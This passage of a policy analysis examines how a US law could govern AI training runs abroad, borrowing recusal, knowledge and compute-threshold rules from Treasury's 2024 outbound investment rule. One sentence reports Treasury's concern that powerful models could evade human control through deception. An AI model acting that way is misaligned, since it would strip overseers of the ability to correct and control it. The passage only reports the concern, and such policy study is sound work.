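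The developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the partner still needs what it is offering. After signing, it would be responsible for using the rights it had negotiated, even if it held only a fifth of the votes. This approach would not help with ventures formed before the law, and a partner with other suppliers might refuse the terms, so minority ventures would remain one of the easier ways to escape the duty.

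### American executives at foreign labs

The remaining provision covers Americans who work for foreign firms that no American controls. Without it, a fund manager could leave California for a fund in Singapore and approve the same Chinese deals from there. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the provision as a measure against loopholes and also uses a foreign fund as its example.

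A US person "knowingly directs" a deal by using authority at a foreign firm to direct, order, decide upon or approve it, knowing that it would be banned for an American. The person must have authority to make decisions for the firm or take a substantial part in them, as an officer, a director or someone else with executive responsibilities. Authority held as part of a group counts, because otherwise the rule would miss the many firms where committees choose investments. Treasury's draft also named senior advisers, but Treasury removed them after a commenter pointed out that people who only advise do not normally decide anything.

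The 2024 rule covers directing a deal only if the deal is banned. The COINS Act's definition also includes directing reportable deals, according to Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule*.

The equivalent for training would be an American chief scientist at an independent lab in Paris who approves a training run that an American developer could not lawfully start. The power to approve the run would matter more than the job title. A chief scientist who designs the run but leaves the decision to others would probably not be directing it.

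Two of Treasury's choices would cause trouble in a law on AI training. Treasury said that approving a firm's annual budget, staffing or procurement is unlikely to count as directing a deal. But an AI lab may in effect approve a training run by assigning 20,000 chips to one team for three months, which looks like routine budgeting. A training law would have to count that decision. Treasury also excluded managing an investment after the deal is complete. The most important decision in a training run may come halfway through, when a test shows a dangerous ability and someone has to choose whether to continue. Decisions to continue after a bad result, or to extend the run, should therefore count as new approvals.

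### Engineers and equity pay

The 2024 rule does not cover ordinary work. One commenter argued that Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks, and that the president's emergency powers did not allow this. Treasury answered that providing such access through a US person is not a covered transaction. An American engineer can therefore join a lab in Shenzhen and help train its largest model without breaching this particular rule.

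The engineer can also accept shares or stock options as pay, under an exception that Treasury added in the final rule. The exception makes sense in a rule about investment but fits less well with the rule's concern about intangible benefits, since a good engineer may be worth more to a young lab than an investor with 4% of its shares.

A training law should not necessarily close this gap by putting the full duty on engineers. Most of them cannot commission a test or stop a cluster, so they would risk punishment for other people's decisions. Protecting engineers who report illegal training runs would be more useful.

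Equity pay matters more for executives. An executive whose stock options will rise in value when a model succeeds has a personal reason to approve the training run early and to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. The law could require executives to disclose such interests when they certify a run, or require a second signature from someone who has no such interest.

### Why recusal fails as a safety device

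Recusal, which protects an American executive from liability for directing a deal, means staying out of three activities:

- the formal approval and decision-making process, including making a recommendation
- reviewing, editing, commenting on, approving and signing the transaction documents
- negotiating with the investment target or other counterparty

The executive must stay out of all three. Taking part in any one of them forfeits the protection.

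Suppose that five executives at the Paris lab, including the American chief scientist, are deciding whether to start a run of 5 × 10^25 operations. The lab has no plan to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The scientist recuses themselves by skipping the meeting, making no comment on the training plan and taking no part in negotiations with the data centre. The other four approve the run, and it goes ahead. The scientist has complied with American law, which could not hold the lab or the other four executives responsible because none of them are US persons.

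Treasury accepted this outcome for investments. It noted that recusal protects the individual but does not change how the rule applies to the transaction or to anyone else. Recusal suits a rule meant to keep American help out of a deal, but a safety law gains nothing when an American executive steps aside.

The recusal protection could even discourage an executive from improving the plan. Proposing a pathogen test is arguably a recommendation, and adding a section on security is editing, so either could forfeit the protection. An executive who loses it violates the rule only by directing or approving the run, and voting against the run is neither. But a cautious lawyer would probably tell the executive to say nothing.

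### What could replace it

The simplest replacement is a duty to withhold approval of the run until the lab has a written plan for testing the model, adequate security for the weights, and a clear rule for when to stop. Until then, the chief scientist would have to vote no and record the reasons. An executive with sole authority could hold up the run this way, but one with a single vote out of five could not, and should not be liable for being outvoted.

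A duty to report would help in that second case. If the other four outvoted the scientist, the scientist would have two days to tell an American agency the run's size, location and starting date, and which precautions were missing. The agency would not need the code or the weights. It could not stop a French company's run, but it could contact the French authorities while the run was still going, which is considerably more than recusal would achieve.

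Reporting is a serious risk for the executive, who may break a confidentiality agreement or, in some countries, a secrecy law. An exception for conflicts with local law would be humane, but it would let a host government cancel the duty by passing a conflicting law. A compromise is to excuse the executive from giving details but still require them to refuse approval, since voting no reveals nothing to the US government.

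Foreign labs might respond by keeping Americans off the committees that approve training runs, or by not hiring them as executives. Treasury heard similar worries about jobs, and cited recusal as one reason Americans could still hold senior posts abroad. Without recusal, the worry is stronger. Congress could reduce it by limiting the duty to the largest runs and protecting executives who approve a run in good faith on reasonable evidence. The investment rule's 20-year maximum prison sentence for wilful violations would also be hard to justify for an employee who filed a report late.

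A foreign subsidiary of an American developer could not avoid the duty this way, because its parent would owe it no matter who sat on the committee. The executive's duty would matter mainly at independent foreign labs, where it would last only as long as the lab kept an American in a position to say no.

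## The 2024 knowledge standard: what a US person must find out

An American parent company or executive may not know what a foreign company is doing. The 2024 rule generally imposes duties only on a US person who knows the facts that make a deal reportable or banned. But it defines knowledge so broadly that an investor can count as knowing a fact it never learned.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The Treasury Department recognises three kinds of knowledge in section 850.216 of the rule. The invented examples again involve the American venture fund that wants to buy 4% of an AI start-up in Shenzhen.

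| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | A fact that exists or is substantially certain to occur | The start-up shows the fund its logs for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Awareness of a high probability | A fact that very probably exists or will occur | The start-up gives no figure, but the fund's engineer estimates 3 × 10^25 from the number of chips and the length of the run |
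| Reason to know | An existing fact that the person could have discovered through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" | The start-up published the figure on its website and nobody at the fund looked |

If the fund makes no proper inquiry, Treasury may decide that the fund had reason to know whatever an inquiry would have revealed. The law firm Nixon Peabody calls this a ban on "self-blinding". If the fund inquires diligently and still does not discover the large model, its purchase falls outside the rule.

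Section 850.104 lists seven factors that Treasury considers when it judges an inquiry. For the fund, they might work like this:

1. The questions it asked. It should ask how many chips the start-up used, for how long and for which models.
2. The contractual promises it obtained or tried to obtain. The start-up could warrant that none of its models exceeded 10^25 operations.
3. Its efforts to obtain and consider non-public information, such as training logs or cloud bills.
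4. Public information, the fund's efforts to find it, and whether it fits what the fund already has. If the start-up claims 5 × 10^24 operations but has published a paper describing 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives 1.8 × 10^25.
5. Whether the fund purposefully avoided learning or seeking relevant information, for instance by telling an analyst not to ask about chips.
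6. Warning signs, including evasive answers and a refusal to make contractual promises.
7. Its use of public and commercial databases to check what the start-up said.

Treasury considers all the relevant circumstances, so no single factor is decisive. The fifth factor originally concerned avoiding "learning or sharing" information, according to the law firm WilmerHale's comparison of the draft and final texts. Treasury replaced "sharing" with "seeking", which makes it clearer that deliberately failing to ask counts against the investor.

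### What investors objected to

Many commenters wanted more certainty, and several asked for a safe harbour, which would guarantee protection to an investor that completed specified steps, such as obtaining warranties. The Treasury Department declined because deals differ too much. But it added the sentence about considering all the circumstances, partly because investors may face obstacles when they research companies in China.

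Others said that venture capital deals move quickly and that nobody could review all the public information about a target, much of which is not in English. Treasury pointed out that the rule does not require investors to review all of it. But Treasury does generally expect them to compare a target's answers with commercial databases as well as free sources, as they already do when checking for sanctions or corruption.

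One commenter wanted Treasury to consider only information the investor already had. Treasury refused, saying this could encourage "purposeful blindness". Another commenter argued that a target's refusal to give warranties should not be a warning sign by itself. Treasury kept such refusals on its list of warning signs but said that other facts could affect how much they matter.

Commenters won some narrower changes. Treasury clarified that investors generally need to research only the parties to a deal, although they may have to look into a party's owners or subsidiaries to find out whether it is a covered foreign person. It also removed references to the investor's lawyers after one commenter worried that Treasury would attribute a lawyer's knowledge to the client. But it declined to publish a list of covered foreign persons, although a list would have made much of the research easier.

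Investors also asked what would happen if a target lied. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), which Treasury has expanded several times since, partly answers this. A warranty from the target is not a safe harbour, but it can indicate that the investor had no reason to know the truth if there are no warning signs and no other relevant information is available.

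The same guidance covers American executives at foreign firms. They may use the firm's research into a deal, but they must judge whether it is good enough and consider any contradictions. Under a similar rule for AI training, the American chief scientist in Paris could not simply accept a colleague's statement that a run was below the threshold if the number of chips gave reason to doubt it.

### Learning something after the deal

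The 30-day deadline in section 850.403 for reporting late discoveries applies only when the investor has actual knowledge. The Treasury Department left out "reason to know" so that investors would not have to keep researching a company after a deal closed.

The guidance also addresses companies that change their business after the investment. Suppose the Shenzhen start-up trains its first large model a year after the fund invests. The rule covered the deal from the beginning if the fund knew, or should have known, at the time of the deal that this was highly probable. Otherwise, the fund had no duty to watch for the change, though it is less clear whether it must file a report if it happens to hear about it.

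This is reasonable for a purchase that happens on one day, particularly since a small investor may have little access to the company afterwards. A training run lasts weeks, and its size and dangers can change throughout. Anyone with continuing access to the run, such as a parent company or cloud provider, should have to keep checking until it ends.

### Does a developer's knowledge matter?

A developer has the facts about its own training run, so it does not need the protection that a knowledge standard gives an investor. If a law required proof that the developer's executives knew the run's size, investigators would have to work out who had read which messages, and the company would benefit from keeping its executives uninformed.

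The law should therefore make it a violation to conduct a training run above the threshold without notice, whether or not anyone at the company knew the run's size or location. Knowledge should affect the punishment. A company that misread its logs should get a smaller fine than one that falsified them, and only deliberate violations should be crimes. A developer worried about small measurement errors could file notice whenever its planned run came within, say, 20% of the threshold.

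Under the 2024 rule, the computation that went into an earlier model can count towards the total for a model built from it. A company in Texas that modifies another firm's published model may have no record of that earlier computation. It could read the documentation, ask the original developer, or estimate the amount from the number of parameters and training tokens. If it did this carefully and its estimate was too low, it should not be liable.

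The developer also cannot know in advance everything that a model will be able to do. "Reason to know" could be useful because a developer that never ran a pathogen test would be responsible for what a reasonable test would have shown. But the standard covers only existing facts, so it would apply to an ability that a partly trained version already had but not to one that might appear three weeks later. The law would have to require tests at set points during the training run, so that there was always a recent version to examine.

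### What parents, funders, cloud providers and partners could find out

Other companies involved in a training run know less about it than the developer does, and the knowledge standard suits them better. The table lists possible checks for each company.

| Company | Inquiry it could make | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of a foreign subsidiary | Inspect budgets, chip orders and the cluster's activity logs | The cluster uses far more electricity than the declared runs need; staff move a job to machines the parent cannot monitor |
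| Bank or investor | Ask what the money will pay for, and request a copy of the developer's notice to the agency | The budget includes nothing for safety tests; the repayment schedule assumes a release before tests could finish |
| Cloud provider | Ask whether the customer will train a model and how large the run will be, then compare the answer with actual chip use | Thousands of chips work in step for weeks on an account opened for a customer-service chatbot; several accounts with one payer each stay just below a limit |
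| Minority partner | Ask for the training plan before signing, then use any information rights it negotiated | Board papers stop arriving; the computing budget doubles without explanation |

If the law treats a wholly owned subsidiary's training runs as the parent's own, it could also treat the parent as knowing whatever the subsidiary's managers know. If the parent owns only a majority of the subsidiary, it makes more sense to judge the effort the parent made to find out about the runs.

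For funders, the important question is how closely their money is connected to the training run. The Treasury Department gives the example of an American who invests in a company outside China that has Chinese subsidiaries engaged in listed activities. If the investor has no reason to think the money is for those subsidiaries, the rule generally doesn't cover the investment. If the company says in its prospectus that it is raising money for them, the investor knows enough for the rule to apply. A safety law could similarly distinguish a general loan to an AI company from a loan to pay for a particular cluster.

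Treasury says that a bank that only transfers money for somebody else's deal does not itself make a covered transaction, even if it knows what the deal is. American export controls are stricter. They prohibit financing or servicing a controlled item with knowledge of a violation, which includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. Bloomberg Law's *Outbound Investment Rule Embraces New National Security Paradigm* describes the Commerce Department's October 2024 guidance on this rule. For training runs, the export-control approach would suit a lender that negotiates the terms of a large project, but it would be excessive for a bank that processes thousands of routine payments.

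Cloud providers can measure chip use without reading a customer's data. If a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed, the chips perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. But the provider may not know whether the chips were used for one large training run, ten smaller ones or answering users. It has to ask the customer, and if the customer resells computing time, it may also have to ask who is using the chips. If the chips belong to a foreign company such as G42, the American developer would need a contract that gave it access to the usage records.

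A minority partner has the fewest ways of checking. If it asks about a run and the managing partner refuses to answer, the minority partner should not be able to claim that it made a reasonable inquiry and learned nothing. It could at least be required to report the refusal to the agency.

### A run that grows past the threshold

Two of the three kinds of knowledge cover future events. A person can have actual knowledge that something is substantially certain to occur, or be aware that it is highly probable. "Reason to know" covers only facts that already exist, which matters when a developer extends a training run.

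Suppose a safety law has a threshold of 10^26 operations. A Norwegian company plans an 80-day run of 8 × 10^25 operations, or 10^24 a day, which would take about 29,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. An American parent owns 70% of the company and an American partner owns 20%. An American bank has lent the company money for the run, and an American cloud provider rents it the chips.

On day 60, the training team recommends continuing for another 40 days because the model is still improving. The managers agree on day 70. The run passes 10^26 operations on day 100 and ends on day 120, at 1.2 × 10^26. The next table shows when each company would know about the crossing if the law copied the 2024 definition of knowledge and the duty to report later discoveries.

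| Company | What it learns | When it "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company conducting the run | It receives the recommendation on day 60 and approves it on day 70 | Perhaps day 60, if managers usually accept such advice; day 70 at the latest |
| American parent | Nobody tells it about the extension, and it does not ask | Day 100, when the crossing becomes an existing fact that it could have discovered |
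| Cloud provider | On day 75, the customer asks to keep the chips for 40 more days | Day 75 if it knows they are all working on one model; otherwise day 100, if reasonable questions would have revealed the run |
| Bank | On day 90, the borrower reports the run's new planned size | Day 90; if a late-discovery duty covered the change, a 30-day deadline would fall on day 120 |
| Minority partner | Board papers describing the extension arrive on day 110 | Day 110, or day 100 if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the crossing |

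The parent would have no reason to know about the crossing for 30 days after the managers decided to extend the run. By then, the run would already be above the threshold, and any precautions the law required beforehand would be late. An inattentive parent would also be better off than one that asked questions on day 70.

Treasury's guidance might narrow this gap. In discussing later changes in a company's business, Treasury considers whether the investor "should have had" an awareness that a future event was highly probable. This seems to extend the duty of inquiry to future events, although the definition of "reason to know" mentions only existing ones. A new law should state explicitly whether the duty covers future events, because a company facing a large fine would rely on the narrower wording.

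The easiest solution is for the law to define the relevant fact as a plan to exceed the threshold. The plan exists on day 70, so the parent has reason to know about it from that day. The 2024 rule does something similar for joint ventures, which it covers if the American partner knows that the venture "plans to engage" in a listed activity. Treasury names business plans and board presentations as evidence of what an investor plans. Those documents would be just as useful in an investigation of a training run.

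It would also help to require the developer to declare the most computation it might use and to file again before exceeding that maximum. In the example, the Norwegian company would declare 8 × 10^25 and would need a new filing to continue past day 80, which is 20 days before it would reach the threshold. The parent, bank and cloud provider could write the same maximum into their contracts, so they would not have to predict anything.

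Some developers might repeatedly plan runs just below the threshold and then extend them. The knowledge standard deals with this well because it includes awareness of a high probability. If a company had extended its last four runs by half, it could hardly deny on the first day of the fifth that the run would probably reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

### Ignorance and excessive caution

Critics complain both that knowledge standards reward people for staying ignorant and that they frighten people into doing far more than the law requires. The 2024 rule gives investors little reason to stay ignorant before a deal, because Treasury can count avoiding questions against them and treat them as knowing the answers. The protection is much weaker after the deal, when only actual knowledge creates a duty and an investor may prefer not to look. A training law that copied both standards would have the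 same weakness during a training run, when ignorance could do the most harm.

The complaint about excessive caution is harder to dismiss. Nixon Peabody notes that the rule imposes heavy research burdens but gives investors no way to get a deal cleared or even obtain an advisory opinion. McDermott's *Lessons from the US Treasury's OISP* lists questionnaires, staff training, recusal policies and restrictions in trading systems among the ways to comply with the rule. An investor who faces these burdens and still cannot be sure of the result may reject a lawful deal.

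It is hard to tell how often this happens. In its October 2026 proposal, the Treasury Department reported about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, although it had originally planned for up to 318 a year. Investors may have avoided lawful deals, failed to report some deals, or lost interest in Chinese technology for other reasons.

Treasury's proposal would ban covered investments in Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system", the administration's new name for an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Investors would no longer have to find out how much computation a model used, which is one of the harder questions. But the proposal would make the research easier by banning more deals. A safety law that avoided the same question by requiring a safety case for every training run would cover university coursework.

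Excessive caution would also have different effects under a safety law. An overcautious developer might run extra tests, which could be useful, but an overcautious cloud provider might turn away small companies or demand confidential details about their models. Large developers with their own chips would be unaffected by the provider's caution.

A narrow safe harbour would reduce this problem. The agency could give each notified run a registration number and let cloud providers and lenders confirm its declared maximum. A provider that checked the number, compared the maximum with actual chip use and reported any excess within two days would have done enough, unless it had other warning signs. Treasury had reason to be wary of protecting investors who merely collected promises from a Chinese company, but a cloud provider would be checking a developer's promise against its own records of chip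 use.

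## The 2024 compute thresholds and how they would count a training run

A cloud provider can compare a training run with its declared maximum only if both sides count the computation the same way. The 2024 rule sets three compute thresholds for AI, but its definitions give no method for counting operations. The lack of a method seldom matters to an investor, who usually has only a rough estimate, but a developer whose run will end near a threshold would need to know exactly what to include.

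### What triggers a ban or a report

The rule also looks at what an AI system is for, and any one of the triggers below is enough.

| Trigger | Deal banned | Deal reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most systems | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 |
| Training compute, systems using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^24 | More than 10^23 |
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The company designed the system exclusively for this use, or intends it for this use | The company designed the system partly for this use |
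| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses) or robot control | No ban on this ground | The company intends the system for this use |

The Treasury Department set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data because such models could help someone design a biological weapon. This data records things like the order of the chemical units in a strand of DNA or a protein.

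The rule does not explain how to measure whether a model is trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose a company trains a general model with 5 × 10^24 operations and spends 30% of them on protein sequences. That is 1.5 × 10^24 operations on biology, but a deal with the company would only have to be reported. A 1.1 × 10^24 operation model specialised in biology would trigger the ban, despite using less biological training. A safety law could avoid this inconsistency by counting the operations spent on biological data separately.

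Commenters argued more about the use triggers, saying that investors would struggle to tell a system designed for military use from one designed exclusively for it. The Treasury Department answered that investors could look at the developer's funding, customers, test results and training data, and that the compute thresholds would sometimes settle the matter anyway. It refused to exempt medical robots and cars from the robot trigger because armies could use similar technology.

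### How Treasury chose the numbers

In July 2024, Treasury asked for comments on several possible compute thresholds. The options were 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations for the general ban, 10^23 or 10^24 for the biological ban, and 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 for reports. Treasury eventually chose 10^25 for the general ban (the middle option), 10^24 for the biological ban (the more lenient one) and 10^23 for reports (the strictest one).

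Several commenters wanted the general ban to start at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump later revoked. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already reached 10^25. Another wanted biological models to be subject only to reporting, because the evidence linking their training compute to their danger was inconclusive. No commenter expressed a preference among the three proposed reporting thresholds.

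Treasury mainly looked at how many large models existed at each level of training compute and where they came from. It chose 10^23 operations because this would capture Chinese models at the lower end of the large models released by then. The thresholds for the bans captured several more capable Chinese models. Treasury worried that powerful models could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception, but it did not explain why these abilities would appear at 10^25 operations specifically.

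This is a reasonable way to find China's leading developers, as the investment rule needs to do, but it does not show that 10^25 operations is the right threshold for a safety duty. Other proposals differ widely on where the danger starts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The four that specify thresholds set limits for prohibiting a training run that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

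Treasury had also asked whether the thresholds should account for unusually good training data, the removal of safety features, and techniques such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The final rule addresses safety features through its definition of "develop" but makes no adjustment for data quality or for techniques like chain of thought. It requires Treasury to review the thresholds periodically, and Treasury now proposes to drop them for AI.

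### Modifying another company's model

The use and compute triggers apply only if the foreign company "develops" an AI system. The definition covers every stage before serial production, including design, prototypes and "substantive modification". Treasury added the word "substantive" after a commenter asked it to exclude companies that merely configure or test technology they have bought. Changing what a model can do or removing its safeguards counts as development, but routine maintenance does not.

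Two notes narrow the definition further. One covers software built on someone else's model. The rule defines an AI system to include any tool that relies even partly on a model, so an accounting app in Shanghai that sends questions to a very large model might seem to exceed 10^25 operations. Under this note, the app's maker is not developing an AI system unless it also designs or substantively modifies the underlying model.

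The other note covers fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. A company may fine-tune another firm's model without triggering the rule if the use is strictly internal and non-commercial. This exception does not cover military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. It does cover other cybersecurity work, so a Chinese hospital could fine-tune a model to protect its own network. The exception would not apply if the hospital sold the result.

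Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou downloads a published model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It spends 10^22 operations removing the safeguards, which could take five days on 64 H100 chips, and then sells the model. An American investment in the start-up would probably be banned, because the earlier developer's computation can count towards the total.

If a safety law copied this approach, an American company that fine-tuned the same model to answer customers' questions about insurance might have to produce a full safety case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the main training phase, so thousands of small companies can afford it. The law could instead set a separate threshold for further training of an existing model. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit such training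 above 10^23 operations.

A separate threshold would spare the insurance company but also miss the removal of safeguards, which takes very little computation. The original training run is probably the best place to deal with that. Before publishing the weights, the developer could test how dangerous the model becomes without its safeguards. The government would then supervise one developer instead of everyone who downloads the model.

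The exception for internal use should not carry over to safety duties either, at least for large amounts of new training. A developer's internal use of a dangerous model is one of the reasons to regulate training, even though an investor may have little to fear from a company that adapts a model only for its own staff.

### Two Chinese models

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 and think the rule banned the deal.

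An estimate based on chip time is similar. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would have performed about 4 × 10^24 operations. By either estimate, compute alone would have made a deal with DeepSeek reportable but not banned.

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5 in February 2026. The company reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which come to about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. That is twice the total for DeepSeek-V3 but below the compute threshold for the ban. However, the Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so the rule prohibits any covered transaction with the company, regardless of model size.

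The formula leaves out computation after the main training phase. If Zhipu's later computation came to nearly half that of the main phase, GLM-5's total would exceed 10^25 operations. An outside investor could not tell from the published figures whether it did.

### How quickly a large cluster passes the thresholds

The next table shows how long three groups of chips would take to reach each threshold if they ran at 40% of peak speed. The first group is at the site at Øvrebø in Norway, and the third is the capacity that Epoch AI projected for OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus in December 2026. The last column again uses an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

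| Operations | Øvrebø (51,000 H100-equivalents) | 100,000 H100s | Abu Dhabi (253,000 H100-equivalents) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 82 minutes | 42 minutes | 16 minutes | $140,000 |
| 10^24 | 14 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 6 days | 3 days | 27 hours | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 57 days | 29 days | 11 days | $140 million |

The threshold of 10^23 operations is far too low for a duty on American developers. In one week, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about 240 runs of that size, many of them small experiments that nobody would release, and a training law would have to classify each one. The same threshold is less of a burden in the investment rule, because one large model is enough to make a Chinese company's activities reportable and the investor files one report per deal.

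A start-up that raised $20 million could now afford even a training run of 10^25 operations, so crossing that threshold no longer shows that a company is very large. The threshold is still useful, because a company that can spend $14 million on one run can also afford to file a notice. An elaborate safety case, however, might cost a substantial share of that sum.

A run in Abu Dhabi could pass 10^25 operations in little more than a day, so a government might also want companies to register large clusters in advance. A commenter suggested that the investment rule cover clusters with fast internal networks and enough total speed to train frontier models. Treasury said it would consider this later because it needed to avoid covering ordinary commercial computing. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would license or monitor clusters above 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second, which is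 about 100 or 1,000 H100s. At those levels a government would have to supervise many ordinary data centres, but with a much higher limit it could learn which foreign sites to watch.

### Reinforcement learning after the main phase

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used this method on a large scale to make "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds designed before these models existed would not have covered them, although they were clearly at the frontier.

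The 2024 rule sets its thresholds by how much computing power a company used to train a system, wording broad enough to include reinforcement learning. But the rule does not specify whether to count the computing power used to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Generating these attempts is technically inference, even though their only purpose is training.

The answer could determine whether a threshold applies. Suppose a model the size of GLM-5 generates 30 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a quarter of them.

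| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 6 × 40 billion parameters × 28.5 trillion tokens | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 40 billion × 30 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Learning from a quarter of them | 6 × 40 billion × 7.5 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |

The total is 8.6 × 10^24 operations without the attempts, which is below the threshold for a ban, and 1.1 × 10^25 with them, which is above it. A safety law should count the attempts, including those the software discards, because the developer needed them to improve the model and can easily measure them.

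A cumulative total creates another problem if a developer keeps updating one model for years. A minor update would eventually push the model past the threshold, and a much larger update after that would not trigger another notice. The developer should therefore give new notice whenever it plans a large amount of additional training, even if the model passed the threshold long ago.

### Distillation

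Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher uses 100 billion parameters on each token and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating five trillion tokens of answers with it takes 10^24 operations, and training a student with 20 billion parameters on those answers takes another 6 × 10^23. Even if the law counts both steps, the student's total is only 1.6 × 10^24.

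The law could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, which would put the student well above 10^25. But then a tiny model that had learned from only a few thousand of the teacher's answers would also exceed the threshold. It would be better to apply the same duty to any student that performs about as well as its teacher on tests for dangerous abilities, whatever its training compute.

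When one company trains both the teacher model and the student model, the agency will already know about the teacher and can ask about planned students in the same notice. A company that distils somebody else's model is harder to find, particularly if it buys that model's answers through ordinary customer accounts.

### Training runs split between countries

Splitting a training run between countries to avoid a threshold should be easy to counter. If a developer performs 6 × 10^24 operations in Norway and another 6 × 10^24 on the same model in Abu Dhabi, it has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The 2024 rule counts the computation used to train a system and does not specify where that computation must take place. A training law should likewise count computation wherever it occurs, including inside the United States. Otherwise a developer could do most of the training in Texas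 and finish the model abroad without exceeding the limit for offshore runs.

This would be hard to enforce because each cloud provider in the example would see a run below 10^25 and might honestly report that nothing unusual had happened. The agency could connect the two parts if the developer had to give both providers the same registration number for the model. A developer that wanted to hide the connection would then have to lie to at least one provider.

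Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across many sites because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, it requires fewer exchanges of parameter updates between machines than other training does. Twenty small sites could generate attempts while one larger site trained the model on those attempts. The small sites would appear to their owners to be doing inference. This is another reason to make the developer responsible for the total compute, since only the developer is sure to know what all the sites are for.

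### Computation spent on answering

A developer can also get better answers from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation for each answer. Ansari finds that the main compute-threshold regimes put no obligations on inference.

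*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If both weights were 1, a model trained with 10^24 operations that used 10^17 on each answer would score 41, as would one trained with 10^26 operations that used 10^15 on each answer. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and it would be difficult to apply before training begins because users may later choose how long the model works on an answer.

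To handle the problem, a training-run duty should require the developer to test each partly trained version with at least as much computation per answer as it expects staff or customers to use. A pathogen test that gives the model ten seconds would show little about what it could do in ten hours. But if the developer or a customer later finds a way to use far more computation, the tests will be out of date, and a law that covers only training will not require new ones.

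### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, so by the third year the training run would fall below a fixed threshold of 10^25.

Cheaper chips and larger budgets push more models above any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. The number added each year also grows, which could leave a regulator with too many models to review.

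These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would keep the number of reviews manageable but exempt more models with abilities that regulators already consider dangerous. Lowering it would cover those models along with many harmless ones. An agency could raise the compute threshold over time and add specific tests for known dangers, which would still cover a model that was trained with little compute but could help make a pathogen.

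Someone also has to update the thresholds promptly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the European Union, where the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without going through the full legislative process. It also recommends using test results to adjust compute thresholds. This seems sensible, because a regulator that knew which abilities had appeared at which level of compute would have a better basis for its threshold than Treasury had in 2024.

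### Regulating models or developers

Despite these problems, compute is hard to replace because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when there is nothing yet to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute and that data centre operators may be able to check the figure, but it advises against using training compute alone.

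*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold keeps the burden low, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This is true if the threshold stays near the frontier, but not if it is 10^25 operations, which 100,000 H100s can complete in three days.

Critics doubt that compute is a good enough measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari treats them as a useful first filter that cannot govern AI by themselves. This approach suits a duty on training runs. A developer whose run exceeded the threshold would have to give notice and run tests, and the results would determine what else it had to do. If the model proved harmless, the developer's burden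 would be relatively small.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, so *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes regulating the developer instead of the model. A company whose overall AI work was large enough would have duties for all its important models, whether it made them through a long main training phase, reinforcement learning or constant small updates. Splitting a training run into smaller pieces would not let it avoid those duties.

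This would suit offshore training because the law could count all the computation that a developer and its controlled foreign entities use for training in a year, wherever the chips are. Moving a run from Texas to Abu Dhabi would not change the total. The developer would still need a way to separate important runs from minor experiments, but it could propose one to the agency for approval.

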